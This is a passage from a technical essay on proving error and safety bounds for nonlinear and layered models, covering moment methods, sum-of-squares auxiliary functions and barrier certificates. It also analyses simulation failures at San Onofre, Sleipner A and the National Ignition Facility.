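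In a system without randomness, a small error can change the long-run behaviour altogether. The rule $x \to 3.83\,x(1-x)$ settles into a cycle of three values, near 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. If 3.83 is changed to 3.828, irregular bursts keep interrupting the cycle. Starting from the same value, the two rules never differ by more than 0.0005 in a single step, but if the bursts are the harm, only the first rule is safe once it settles. For some such systems, mathematicians can still bound an average directly from the equations.

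A correct average is also not enough for most guarantees. A machine that is too hot for only a millionth of the time may still be certain to overheat at least once within the time horizon, and overheating once may be enough to cause harm.

### The hawkmoth dispute

Forecasters deal with uncertain starting states by replacing a single prediction with a probability distribution. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this remedy fails if the equations themselves are slightly wrong. They call the problem the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

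Their example is a pond of fish. A modeller predicts next week's population, as a fraction of the maximum, with the rule $4x(1-x)$. The true rule differs from this by at most 0.005. They started both rules from the same cluster of 1,024 points and sorted the results into 32 bins. The two distributions were similar after two and four weeks, but hardly overlapped after eight. They then repeated the test with 2,048 random starting clusters. After eight weeks, the model's distribution was close to the true one in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the KL divergence was 7 or more, which indicates almost no overlap.

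Frigg and colleagues simulated casinos that each started with £1,000,000 and set their odds using the model's four-week forecasts. Even with forecasts this short, most casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds and none lasted more than 40, although the gamblers had no extra information. The casinos lost most on events that the model wrongly treated as very unlikely, and errors of this kind matter most for a limit on rare harm.

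Frigg and colleagues attribute the divergence of distributions to a lack of structural stability, though they acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this. A system is structurally stable if any small enough change to its equations leaves trajectories that match the originals apart from a slight distortion. They argue that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model should first show that it has this property.

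Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that model error sometimes destroys a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but question how common this is. They argue that a structurally unstable system need not have large errors, that one-step error is a poor measure of how close two models are, and that modellers should judge each case separately. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They maintain that structural instability combined with model error limits useful probability forecasts in principle.

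Simple examples support the critics by showing that structural stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good forecast over a fixed period. The frictionless oscillator is not structurally stable, because even the slightest friction turns its closed loops into spirals that end at rest. But if friction shrinks the swings by 0.1% per unit of time, the frictionless model's prediction is only 1% off after ten units. The doubling rule is structurally stable if we join 0 and 1 to make a circle, but a model that adds 0.005 at each step is still far from the true trajectory within a few steps.

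The ordinary exponential bound, applied to a narrow cluster of starting states, is enough to explain the fish pond too. Errors in $4x(1-x)$ double each week on average. If the model adds an error of 0.005 every week, the total reaches 0.075, more than two bins, after four weeks and exceeds the whole range from 0 to 1 after eight.

Frigg and colleagues are right, though, that a probability from a nonlinear model deserves trust only for as long as somebody can bound the model's error. In a layered model, at least, one can run the coarse and fine rules side by side, as they did for the pond.

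They also suggest fixing this by setting the odds as if no event had a probability below some threshold. With a threshold of 20%, their casino survived. The same rule would be severe for safety cases, because nobody could then claim that the risk of an accident was below 20%.

### Certifying a horizon

A horizon certificate is a proof that a model's predictions stay within a tolerance for a given time, called the horizon. According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), classical methods for simplified engineering models certified horizons of tens of seconds. That is enough to regulate a machine, but about a tenth of what planning requires. Learned world models can run stably for much longer, but nobody has certified those longer horizons.

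Wang's *Certified World Models* tries to close this gap with symmetry. Suppose a model predicts how a robot arm pushes a block across a table. If turning the scene by 90 degrees always turns the prediction by 90 degrees too, the model is equivariant under that rotation. Wang proves that the prediction error is then exactly the same in both scenes, however far ahead the model predicts. The proof assumes that the real dynamics have the same symmetry, that the encoder (which compresses the scene into numbers) and the predictor both respect it, and that rotating two encoded scenes does not change the distance between them.

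If these conditions hold for a few basic symmetries, they hold for every combination. In one test, Wang trained a network on six basic operations and found it accurate to machine precision on all 64 combinations, while an ordinary network got worse as the combinations got longer. But the theorem only guarantees that the error is equal across situations, so a model that meets the conditions can still be badly wrong in all of them.

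A separate theorem supplies the horizon. It needs a way of measuring distance, possibly different at each state, under which one step of the model never stretches a small difference by more than a factor $\Lambda$. Let $\kappa$ describe how unevenly this measure weights different states and directions. A starting error $\epsilon$ then stays below a tolerance $a$ for at least

$$T = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(a/\epsilon) - \tfrac12 \ln\kappa}{\ln\Lambda} \right\rfloor$$

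steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $a = 0.1$, $\kappa = 4$ and $\Lambda = 1.5$, the horizon is 9 steps. Conserved quantities such as energy can do better. If the model changes one by at most 0.001 per step, its error in that quantity after 1,000 steps is at most 1, even if the rest of the system is chaotic.

The theorem bounds how far two runs of the *model* drift apart. It does not bound the distance between the model and the world, because it has no term for the new error the model makes at each step. Such a term is easy to add mathematically, but it requires a proven upper bound on that error, which nobody can get by examining the model alone. The theorem also uses a linear approximation that holds only for small differences.

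Wang's tests were small. Three networks trained on Lorenz's 1963 equations had error-growth rates within 8% of the true rate. On a chaotic system of 40 variables, an equivariant network recovered the whole set of growth rates accurately, while an ordinary network overestimated the fastest by a factor of about 3.4. Wang used each network's rates to decide when to take a limited number of new measurements. The forecast error exceeded the tolerance in 10% of steps with the equivariant network's rates and in 63% with the ordinary network's, which led Wang to take measurements too early and run out. For a simulated task of pushing an object, the growth rates did not predict the actual error at all.

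Underestimating the growth rate is dangerous, while overestimating it only wastes measurements. Wang's networks learned the 40-variable system from its complete state, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network on slow variables alone, and its growth rate was eight times too low. For very small errors, a horizon calculated from that rate would be about eight times too long. The theorem would still be correct about the network, but a safety guarantee needs a horizon for the system the network is meant to model.

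In a companion paper, *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026), Wang checks such horizons against recorded errors. The certified horizon was conservative, typically about two thirds as long as the measured one. Wang describes the result as an audit of situations like those in the test data, rather than a guarantee about every state the system could reach.

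## Can a safety quantity be bounded without a closure?

A safety proof may need only one number from the fine model, such as an average temperature or the chance that a pressure exceeds its limit. A closure would supply the missing averages by assumption. We can instead leave them unknown, write down inequalities that every true solution must satisfy, and find the largest value of the safety quantity that these inequalities allow. The true value cannot exceed this bound. This method keeps the fine model's equations exact, so there is no link error to estimate, but the bound may be very loose.

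### Bounding an average that does not close

A particle on a line shows how this works. Its position $x$ follows

$$dx = (x - x^3)\,dt + dW,$$

where the first term pulls it towards $+1$ or $-1$ and $W$ is random jostling. For any smooth function $V$, the average of $V(x)$ changes at the rate $\langle \mathcal{L}V \rangle$, where

$$\mathcal{L}V = (x - x^3)\,V' + \tfrac12 V''.$$

The second term comes from the noise. In the steady state no average changes, so $\langle \mathcal{L}V \rangle = 0$. Choosing $V = x^2$ gives

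$$\langle x^4 \rangle = \langle x^2 \rangle + \tfrac12,$$

one equation with two unknowns. Choosing $V = x^4$ adds a second equation but also a third unknown, $\langle x^6 \rangle$.

A common closure assumes a bell-shaped distribution, for which $\langle x^4 \rangle = 3\langle x^2 \rangle^2$. This closure predicts $\langle x^2 \rangle = 0.61$, but the true value is 0.89. An engineer who relied on it would underestimate how far the particle strays, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

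The alternative uses only the fact that a variance cannot be negative, so $\langle x^4 \rangle \ge \langle x^2 \rangle^2$. Combining this with the exact equation gives $\langle x^2 \rangle^2 \le \langle x^2 \rangle + \tfrac12$, so $\langle x^2 \rangle \le 1.37$ and $\langle x^4 \rangle \le 1.87$. If harm occurs when $|x| \ge 3$, then $x^4$ is at least 81 in every harmful state, and the chance of finding the particle in one is at most $1.87/81$, or 2.3%. The true chance is about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, so the bound holds but is about 100 trillion times too high.

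Higher moments (averages of higher powers of $x$) tighten it. The exact equations for $V = x^4$ and $V = x^6$ express $\langle x^6 \rangle$ and $\langle x^8 \rangle$ in terms of $\langle x^2 \rangle$. Since the average of a square is never negative,

$$0 \le \big\langle (x^4 - 3x^2 + \tfrac32)^2 \big\rangle = 7\,(1 - \langle x^2 \rangle),$$

which proves that $\langle x^2 \rangle$ is at most 1.

One can arrange the moments in a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues exactly when every such square has a non-negative average. Semidefinite programming optimises over matrices of this kind, so it finds the best limit without anyone having to guess the right polynomial.

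| Highest moment used | Lower limit on $\langle x^2 \rangle$ | Upper limit on $\langle x^2 \rangle$ | Upper limit on the chance that $\lvert x\rvert \ge 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0 | 1.37 | 0.023 |
| 8th | 0.607 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 12th | 0.841 | 0.913 | 0.000084 |
| True value | 0.893 | 0.893 | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ |

The average is soon known within a few per cent, but the rare event needs much higher moments. In this example every moment follows from the second one, through

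$$\langle x^{k+2} \rangle = \langle x^k \rangle + \frac{k-1}{2}\,\langle x^{k-2} \rangle,$$

so going further is cheap. The 144th moment gives a limit of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$, only 15 times the true value. *Goldilocks and the bootstrap* (2025) describes another one-variable problem in which the second moment determines all the others. With several variables, the number of unknown moments usually grows with the order, and nobody could go as far as the 144th.

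### Limits for chemical reactions

When two molecules must meet to react, the average reaction rate depends on a product of molecule counts, and the equations for the averages don't close. *Rigorous bounds on the stationary distributions of the chemical master equation* (Kuntz, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) applies the moment method to Schlögl's model, in which a substance helps to produce more of itself. The paper reports 30 bounds on each of the first three moments, each taking about one second to calculate. The upper and lower bounds approached the true values.

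For a version of the model with two typical molecule counts, the method gives an upper limit of 98 on the average count and of $6.37 \times 10^{51}$ on the 25th moment. The first limit implies that the chance of finding at least 200 molecules is at most $98/200$, or 49%. The second implies that it is at most $6.37 \times 10^{51}/200^{25}$, or about two in a million. So the method can prove that an event is very unlikely, which a bound on total variation distance rarely can, provided the solver can bound a high enough moment.

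They also used the moments to bound the whole distribution. They kept only counts below a cut-off and used a moment to bound the probability beyond it, which gave a proven bound on the total variation error. When the cut-off was too low to include the second typical count, the error bound stayed large, a sign that something lay outside the part they had modelled. Adding moments never loosens the bounds but may not make them exact, for instance because the system may have several steady states and because the inequalities ignore that molecules come in whole numbers.

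A guarantee usually concerns a system that has not reached steady state. *Dynamic Bounds on Stochastic Chemical Kinetic Systems Using Semidefinite Programming* (Dowdy and Barton, 2018) handles this case by multiplying the unclosed moment equations by $e^{\rho(T-t)}$ and integrating from time 0 to $T$. The resulting equations relate the moments at the start and end to weighted integrals of the moments over the interval, which must satisfy the same positivity conditions as the moments themselves. In a test with three molecules of one substance and four of another, the bounds enclosed the exact mean at every time. More values of $\rho$ tighten the bounds but enlarge the calculation.

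The same idea works for systems of many cells, each in one of two states, such as infected or healthy. *Bootstrapping Nonequilibrium Stochastic Processes* (2025) combines the exact steady-state equations with the requirement that every pattern of states has a non-negative probability.

### Auxiliary functions

The function $V$ can also be the proof itself. Let a system follow $dx/dt = f(x)$, let $\varphi$ be the quantity of interest, and let all trajectories stay bounded. If someone finds a $V$ and a number $U$ such that

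$$f(x) \cdot \nabla V(x) + \varphi(x) \le U \quad \text{for every } x,$$

then the long-time average of $\varphi$ is at most $U$ on every trajectory. The first term is the rate at which $V$ changes along a trajectory, and its long-time average is zero because $V$ stays bounded. Averaging the inequality therefore leaves only $\varphi$ and $U$. Checking it requires no trajectories, so chaos does not make the proof invalid.

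Fantuzzi, Goluskin and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds for deterministic and stochastic dynamical systems using sum-of-squares optimization*, show that noise only adds a term with the second derivatives of $V$. For the particle, an auxiliary function that proves $\langle x^2 \rangle \le 1$ is

$$V = \frac{2x^6 - 15x^4 + 57x^2}{84},$$

because

$$\mathcal{L}V + x^2 - 1 = -\tfrac17\big(x^4 - 3x^2 + \tfrac32\big)^2 \le 0.$$

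Deciding whether a polynomial in many variables ever becomes negative is hard in general. Software instead searches for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which would prove that it is never negative. This search can be written as a semidefinite program.

Goluskin (2016), in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, tested the method on Lorenz's 1963 equations. He bounded 18 averages of products of the three variables, and each of his best upper bounds was within 1% of the highest known value. Raising the degree of $V$ from 4 to 10 lowered the upper bound on the average of $y^4$, scaled by its value at an equilibrium, from 18.8 to 4.18. The highest known value of that scaled average is 4.15.

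Rounding can leave the inequality slightly violated, so a computer's answer alone is not a proof. To address this, Goluskin used interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error, and solved some small problems exactly. Rounding also limits how far raising the degree helps. When he went from degree 8 to degree 10, his verified bound on the average of $y^2$ worsened from 1.1627 to 1.1649.

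*Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* (2017) proves that, for well-behaved systems of ordinary differential equations, auxiliary functions can give upper bounds arbitrarily close to the largest average over all trajectories, including those that never occur in practice. The van der Pol oscillator, for example, settles into a steady cycle from every starting point except the origin, an unstable resting point. For a parameter value of 1, the average of $x^2 + y^2$ is about 4.12 on the cycle but zero at the origin, so no lower bound above zero holds for every trajectory. Fantuzzi, Goluskin and colleagues obtained a lower bound within 1% of the cycle's average by excluding a disc around the origin that trajectories leave and never re-enter.

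Auxiliary functions can also bound how fast errors grow. *Computation of attractor dimension and maximal sums of Lyapunov exponents* (2025) uses them to find upper bounds on a system's average rates of error growth, and these bounds can be much lower than a Lipschitz constant.

### Extreme events and unsafe states

An average can stay low while a brief peak causes harm. Fantuzzi and Goluskin (2019), in *Bounding extreme events in nonlinear dynamics using convex optimization*, bound the peak with two conditions on $V$: it never increases along a trajectory, and it is at least as large as the quantity of interest $\Phi$ everywhere. Then

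$$\Phi(x(t)) \le V(x(t)) \le V(x(0)),$$

so the largest starting value of $V$ limits every later peak.

In a two-variable example where one variable rises before dying away, the true peak was 0.30056373. The upper bound was 1 with a $V$ of degree 2, 0.414 with degree 4, and 0.300569 with degree 6. With degree 8, the bound matched the true peak to eight decimal places.

Bounds derived by hand can be much looser. For the Burgers equation, a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid, the proved bound on the peak of one measure of the flow's steepness grows as the cube of its starting value, while numerical evidence suggests that the peak itself grows as the 3/2 power. The review *Extreme flows* (2026) also reports a case in which the upper and lower bounds coincide.

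The time horizon also matters. Under the rule $x' = x^2 - x^3$, a particle that starts between $-1$ and 0 never rises above 0, but one that starts just above 0 eventually moves to 1. Let $\Phi = 4x(1-x)$, which is at most 0 for the first particle but reaches 1 when the second passes $x = \tfrac12$. A continuous $V$ that covers both cases must be at least 1 just above zero, and so also at zero. $V$ therefore cannot give a bound below 1 for the first particle over unlimited time. This problem does not arise over a fixed period, because a particle that starts close enough to 0 does not reach $\tfrac12$ within that period. Fantuzzi and Goluskin show that, for sufficiently regular systems whose trajectories stay in a bounded region, the bounds can be arbitrarily close to the true maximum over any finite horizon.

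For random systems, a barrier certificate bounds the chance of ever entering a harmful state. It is a function $B$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and increases on average at a rate of at most $c$. Then

$$P(\text{harm within time } T) \le B(x_0) + cT,$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state. To see why, stop the system when it first becomes harmful or at time $T$. The average of $B$ is then at least the probability of harm, but it can't have risen by more than $cT$.

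If $c = 0$, the limit holds for all time. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses such a condition. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) traces the infinite-time result to Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a non-negative quantity with no upward drift ever becomes large.

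The jostled particle will eventually reach $|x| = 3$, so the bound needs a positive $c$ and a finite horizon. With $B = (x/3)^4$, the rate $c$ is 0.076, and a particle that starts at 0 has at most a 76% probability of reaching $|x| = 3$ within ten units of time. With $B = (x/3)^{50}$, the limit falls to 0.03%. The true probability is about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. The best possible $B$ would give a limit very close to the true probability, but finding it amounts to solving the original problem.

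Some of the looseness comes from the conditions themselves. In *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, Chen, Li and Yin (2025) found that the usual conditions are needlessly strict in states where the harm has already happened, and proved tighter limits with weaker conditions.

### How much heat can turbulence carry?

The hardest test of these methods has been turbulent convection, in which a layer of fluid lies between a hot bottom plate and a cold top plate. The Rayleigh number, Ra, measures how strongly buoyancy drives the flow compared with the viscosity and heat diffusion that resist it. The Nusselt number, Nu, is the heat that crosses the layer divided by the heat that would cross if the fluid stayed still.

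The background method bounds Nu without a turbulence closure. It splits the temperature into a chosen profile between the plates and a disturbance from that profile. If an energy-like inequality holds for every possible disturbance, the profile gives an upper bound on Nu. *Infinite Prandtl number convection with Navier-slip boundary conditions* (2025) states that "any stable profile yields an upper bound". *The background method* (Fantuzzi, Arslan and Wynn, 2021) explains that the method is equivalent to using a quadratic $V$ in the auxiliary-function framework. A quadratic $V$ makes the problem manageable but can make the bound much looser. In Goluskin's Lorenz example, a quadratic $V$ gave an upper bound of 7.26 on the scaled average of $y^2$ and a quartic one gave 1.26, while the known maximum is 1.16.

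*A lower bound on the Nusselt number in stochastically forced Rayleigh–Bénard convection* (Földes and Park, 2026) reports that the proved limit for a fluid that sticks to the plates is $\mathrm{Nu} \le C\,\mathrm{Ra}^{1/2}$. Experiments and simulations suggest exponents between 0.28 and 0.38. *Classical 1/3 Nusselt number scaling in highly turbulent compressible convection* (Tiwari and Verma, 2025) found 0.32 in two-dimensional simulations up to a Rayleigh number of $10^{16}$. If that exponent holds, raising Ra from $10^{10}$ to $10^{20}$ multiplies the heat transport by about 1,600 but the proved limit by 100,000, which makes the limit 63 times looser.

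Physicists dispute whether the measured exponent will stay this low. *Ultimate regime of Rayleigh-Benard turbulence* (2024) argues for a transition to a steeper regime with an exponent near 1/2. If that is right, the proved limit would grow about as fast as the heat transport itself. *Optimal heat transport at the edge of energy stability* (2026) describes flows that already reach the 1/2 scaling, but their velocity is optimised for heat transport, so they do not show how a freely moving fluid behaves. For fluids so viscous that inertia does not matter, mathematicians have proved an exponent of 1/3, the value classical theory predicts.

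An engineer who relies on convection to cool a reactor needs a lower limit on Nu, which is much harder to prove. A motionless fluid with Nu = 1 satisfies the equations at every Rayleigh number, even when the slightest disturbance would set it moving. In November 2026, Földes and Park removed this obstacle by adding random heating and cooling of strength $\sigma$. For a very viscous two-dimensional fluid that slides freely along the plates, they proved that

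$$\mathrm{Nu} - 1 \ge c\,(\sigma^3\,\mathrm{Ra})^{7/192}$$

once $\sigma^3\,\mathrm{Ra}$ is large enough. They did so by requiring the auxiliary inequality to hold only after averaging over a short time. The exponent is about 0.036, so for this lower limit to grow tenfold, Ra has to grow by a factor of more than $10^{27}$. The best proved upper exponent in the same setting is 5/12. Neither limit would let an engineer size a cooling system, and Földes and Park did not try to optimise theirs.

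Numerical optimisation can improve on bounds derived by hand. For one quantity in rotating convection with internal heating, *Rapidly rotating internally heated convection* (2026) finds that the explicit bound stops improving on a trivial one at a reduced Rayleigh number of 117, while the numerically optimised bound remains useful up to about 1,590.

### The cost of a certificate

A polynomial of degree 4 in 100 variables has about 4.6 million coefficients, and a general-purpose program needs a 5,151 × 5,151 matrix to check that it is a sum of squares. In ten variables, a polynomial of degree 144, the degree that worked well for the jostled particle, would have about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ coefficients. A litre of water has far too many variables for either calculation.

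Sparsity helps when each variable depends on only a few others. *Sparse decompositions of nonlinear dynamical systems and applications to moment-sum-of-squares relaxations* (2020) splits such a system into subsystems, each containing a variable and everything that influences it, directly or indirectly. If none of the 100 variables has more than four such influences, each subsystem has at most five variables and needs at most 126 coefficients at degree 4, for a total of at most 12,600. *Exploiting Term Sparsity in Moment-SOS hierarchy for Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Schlosser and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the terms missing from the polynomials and keeps the convergence guarantee. But in a fluid every region eventually influences every other, so splitting by influence gains little.

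Symmetry can shrink the problem even more. If the 100 variables are interchangeable, as they might be for identical machines, a symmetric polynomial of degree 4 has only 12 free coefficients. In some shear flows, the worst disturbance varies in only two dimensions. *Bounds on dissipation in three-dimensional planar shear flows* (2025) solves this smaller problem first, then checks that the answer also holds in three dimensions.

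Another approach is to train a neural network as the barrier certificate and then check it formally. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that such a network satisfies if and only if it is a valid certificate, so the check can also identify an invalid one. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into training by using whole regions of states instead of sample points, so the network is a valid certificate when the training loss reaches zero.

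The largest recent example is *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (November 2026), which certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic model with 1,000. Its method depends on the system being monotone, which means that raising a variable now never lowers any variable later. If raising a variable also never makes a harmful state safe, a finite number of checks along a boundary can cover the whole continuous space. In such a traffic model, adding cars to one road may never reduce traffic elsewhere. A plant with a thermostat lacks this property, because a higher temperature now makes the controller reduce the heating.

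No search method works for every system. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every member of one broad class of polynomial systems, whether all trajectories settle to rest.

Even a perfect certificate applies only to the equations it was derived from. Lorenz derived his three equations from those of convection by discarding all but three variables. In his model, Nu equals $1 + 2\langle z \rangle / r$, where $r$ is the Rayleigh number divided by its value at the onset of convection. The exact limit $\langle z \rangle \le r - 1$, proved long before Goluskin's work, therefore implies that Nu stays below 3. In real convection, Nu keeps rising with the Rayleigh number and passes 100.

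## What went wrong in layered simulations that failed?

An error bound for a stack of models depends on assumptions about what each level passes to the next and what it leaves out. In several well-documented failures, such assumptions were false.

### San Onofre: the speed in the wrong gap

In January 2012, a tube began to leak in a steam generator at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California. Each generator carries hot water from the reactor through 9,727 thin U-shaped tubes to boil a separate supply of water around them. The generators in Unit 3, built by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had run for only 11 months. Some tubes had vibrated so strongly that they rubbed against their neighbours. The operator, Southern California Edison, pressure-tested 129 tubes, and eight failed. The leak exposed the public to less than a millionth of the annual radiation limit, but Edison permanently closed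 both of the plant's reactors in 2013.

NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), an inspection report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the chain of programs behind the design. One program calculated the overall flow and pressure in the generator. A second, FIT-III, used these to calculate the speed and density of the mixture of steam and water around the tubes. A third, FIVATS, used the speed and density to predict vibration. Above a critical speed, a tube's movement disturbs the flow in a way that feeds the movement, and the vibration grows rapidly. Engineers call this fluid-elastic instability. The stability ratio $S$ compares the actual speed $V$ with the critical speed $V_c$:

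$$S = \frac{V}{V_c}, \qquad V_c = K f \sqrt{\frac{2\pi \zeta m}{\rho}}.$$

Here $f$ is the tube's natural frequency, $\zeta$ its damping, $m$ its mass per unit length, $\rho$ the density of the surrounding mixture and $K$ a constant from experiments. The ratio must stay below 1. Mitsubishi's calculated values did not exceed 0.5, so the margin seemed comfortable.

FIT-III got the flow speeds wrong. For one tube that three analyses covered, it gave a peak of 2.5 m/s, while another flow program, ATHOS, gave 5.2 m/s when the NRC ran it and 5.6 m/s when Mitsubishi did. The NRC's follow-up report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), concludes that FIT-III had underestimated speeds in the curved part of the tubes by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

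Most of this error came from a definition. Fluid speeds up as it squeezes between tubes, and the design code calculates the speed in the gap as

$$V = V_a\,\frac{P}{P - D},$$

where $V_a$ is the speed the fluid would have without the tubes, $D$ is a tube's diameter and $P$ is the distance between tube centres. The tubes were 0.75 inches wide and their centres 1.0 inch apart, so the speed in the gap should have been 4 times $V_a$. FIT-III used a wider spacing of 1.73 inches, measured in another direction, which gives only 1.77 times $V_a$. That choice alone makes the speed too low by a factor of almost 2.3.

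FIT-III also overestimated the density by a factor of 2.5 to 3, which partly offset the error in speed. With everything else fixed, $S$ is proportional to $V\sqrt{\rho}$. If the speed is too low by a factor of 2.5 and the density is too high by the same factor, $S$ is only 37% too low. The NRC found that the ratios were 20–40% too low.

According to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report No. 99901030/2013-201, Notice of Nonconformance* (2013), Mitsubishi wrote FIT-III in 1978 for tubes arranged in squares, and its research centre adapted the program to triangular arrangements in 1992. After that, the program output the speed in the wide gap, but the engineers who fed its results into FIVATS believed they had the speed in the narrow one.

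Several checks failed to catch this. Design documents that Edison approved listed both spacings, but nobody noticed which one the speeds depended on. Edison's staff questioned FIT-III's results more than once. Mitsubishi responded by comparing the speeds with those in its other triangular designs, but FIT-III had calculated those speeds too. Mitsubishi had validated FIVATS mainly against hand calculations, which could confirm the arithmetic but not the input. It had also multiplied the speeds by 1.5 and called this an extra precaution, but the NRC found that the model needed the factor just to match test data.

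### A vibration that nobody modelled

The wrong speed does not fully explain the damage. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear* points out that the tubes vibrated within the plane of their own U-bend. Designers had guarded only against out-of-plane vibration, because a U-shaped tube bends more easily out of its plane and no such generator was known to have vibrated in-plane. Under a Japanese engineering guideline, designers could ignore in-plane vibration if they had controlled out-of-plane vibration.

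Flat bars between the tubes blocked out-of-plane movement, but only friction against the bars could resist movement along them. The designers had aimed for almost no gap between tube and bar while avoiding pressure that might dent the tubes, so there was little friction. Unit 3's parts were made more precisely than Unit 2's, and Mitsubishi estimated that its tubes and bars pressed together with half the force. In each Unit 3 generator, about 160 tubes had worn against other tubes, compared with two in all of Unit 2, even though Unit 2 had run for about twice as long.

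The NRC found no major difference in flow between the units. In layered-model terms, both units had the same coarse state, and the contact force, a discarded variable, determined which one would leak. The vibration model was also not a sound abstraction, because the tubes could move in a way it did not allow.

Mitsubishi argues that a better flow program would not have revealed the danger, because the stability ratio for out-of-plane vibration stays below 0.75 even with the speeds and densities from ATHOS. That figure assumes that all the supports work. Mitsubishi's own design rule was to assume that one of the 12 support points did not, and under that rule the NRC found ratios above 1 for some tubes. With the correct speeds, the design would therefore have failed Mitsubishi's own test. But Mitsubishi might then have added another bar against out-of-plane movement, which might not have prevented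 in-plane movement.

The error bound for a chain of models that each multiply the error they receive assumes that each model receives the quantity it needs. At San Onofre, even if FIT-III had calculated the wide-gap speed perfectly, FIVATS would still have had the wrong input. The industry's steam generator programme, SGMP, has since tested in-plane vibration and told the NRC that it considers no operating US steam generator susceptible to it.

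### Sleipner A: two errors in one wall

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea, with a concrete base made of 24 hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for attaching the deck when a wall cracked. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the total loss was about $700 million.

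The crack was in a tricell, a small triangular shaft between neighbouring cells. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater that pressed on their walls. To design the walls, engineers first used a finite-element model, which divided the structure into 23,000 blocks and calculated the forces in each. Other software then compared these forces with the strength of the concrete at several thousand places. The important quantity passed from the model to this software was the shear force, which tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next.

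The platform operator's investigation, summarised in Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), found that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were only 53% of the correct values. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) identifies a separate error in the strength calculation. The building code's formula overestimated how much compression along the wall strengthened it, and predicted that the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65 metres. A more detailed model of the reinforced concrete predicted failure under 62 metres.

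The wall was supposed to withstand 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed before 105 metres. Either error alone could have hidden the danger, because the apparent limit would still have been above 105 metres. Correcting only the finite-element model would have left a limit of 120 metres, if that figure uses the correct shear force, as it appears to. Correcting only the strength formula would have given $65/0.53$, or about 123 metres. With both errors, the apparent limit was about 226 metres, three and a half times the real one.

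Statoil's investigators also concluded that calculating the forces correctly would not have been enough, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis. SINTEF, the research institute that advised them, blamed the combination of the finite-element error and poorly anchored reinforcement. Collins and colleagues calculate that the wall could have resisted about 20 metres more water if certain steel bars had been half a metre longer. That would have been enough for the wall to survive the operation, but still short of the required 105 metres.

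The designers made the walls thin to save weight, and they filled in the sharp corners of the tricells to shorten the walls. This made the mesh coarser, with four elements along each wall instead of six. Some elements were also skewed by 13 or 26 degrees, which seemed acceptable because a handbook for the software reported good results up to 45 degrees. Outside reviewers worried about long, narrow elements, and the team ordered extra checks. But rules about element shape don't limit the error in the shear force, and nobody had calculated a limit for that error.

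A hand calculation would have been enough to catch the error. The two ends of a wall together carry the full force of the water, half each by symmetry. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by NAFEMS, an association of engineering simulation users, calculates the shear force for a simplified tricell with a wall spanning 5 metres. At each end, the force per metre of height is the pressure times 2.5 metres, or about 1.6 million newtons under 65 metres of water.

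NAFEMS also found that one simulation can give both the right answer and a wrong one. The forces at the corners of the elements gave the exact shear force even on the coarsest mesh. Adding up the stresses across the wall gave some results with the wrong sign on coarse meshes. Even on the finest mesh, these results differed by about 20% of the true value depending on which side of the section the stresses came from. So the accuracy of the fine model depended on which of its outputs the engineer passed to the next level.

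The design process included expensive, formal quality checks, but the software picked out the critical places for engineers to examine by hand. Because it underestimated the force on the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, it never marked their ends as critical. Ivar (1997), of SINTEF, lists automatic warnings in commercial software among the lessons, along with better teaching of basic mechanics. The engineers designed the replacement base by hand with pre-computer methods, and had built most of it by the time new computer results arrived.

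### The National Ignition Campaign: a calibrated model that still missed

The National Ignition Facility fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder's walls emit X-rays, which burn off the outside of a capsule and drive the rest inwards, compressing the hydrogen fuel inside. Ignition occurs when fusion heats the fuel enough to sustain and spread the reaction. To predict the result, physicists use the laser input to calculate the X-rays, the X-rays to calculate the implosion, and the state of the compressed fuel to calculate the fusion energy.

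The simulations predicted that the chosen design would ignite, but the campaign had reached about a tenth of the conditions for ignition when it ended in September 2012 (Nuclear News, 2013). In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, an official says that the laser had exceeded its design energy and power, and attributes the remaining mysteries to the gap between simulations and data. A review for the US Department of Energy similarly found that the laser's energy reached the capsule less efficiently than expected and that the surface burned off somewhat differently than the models predicted.

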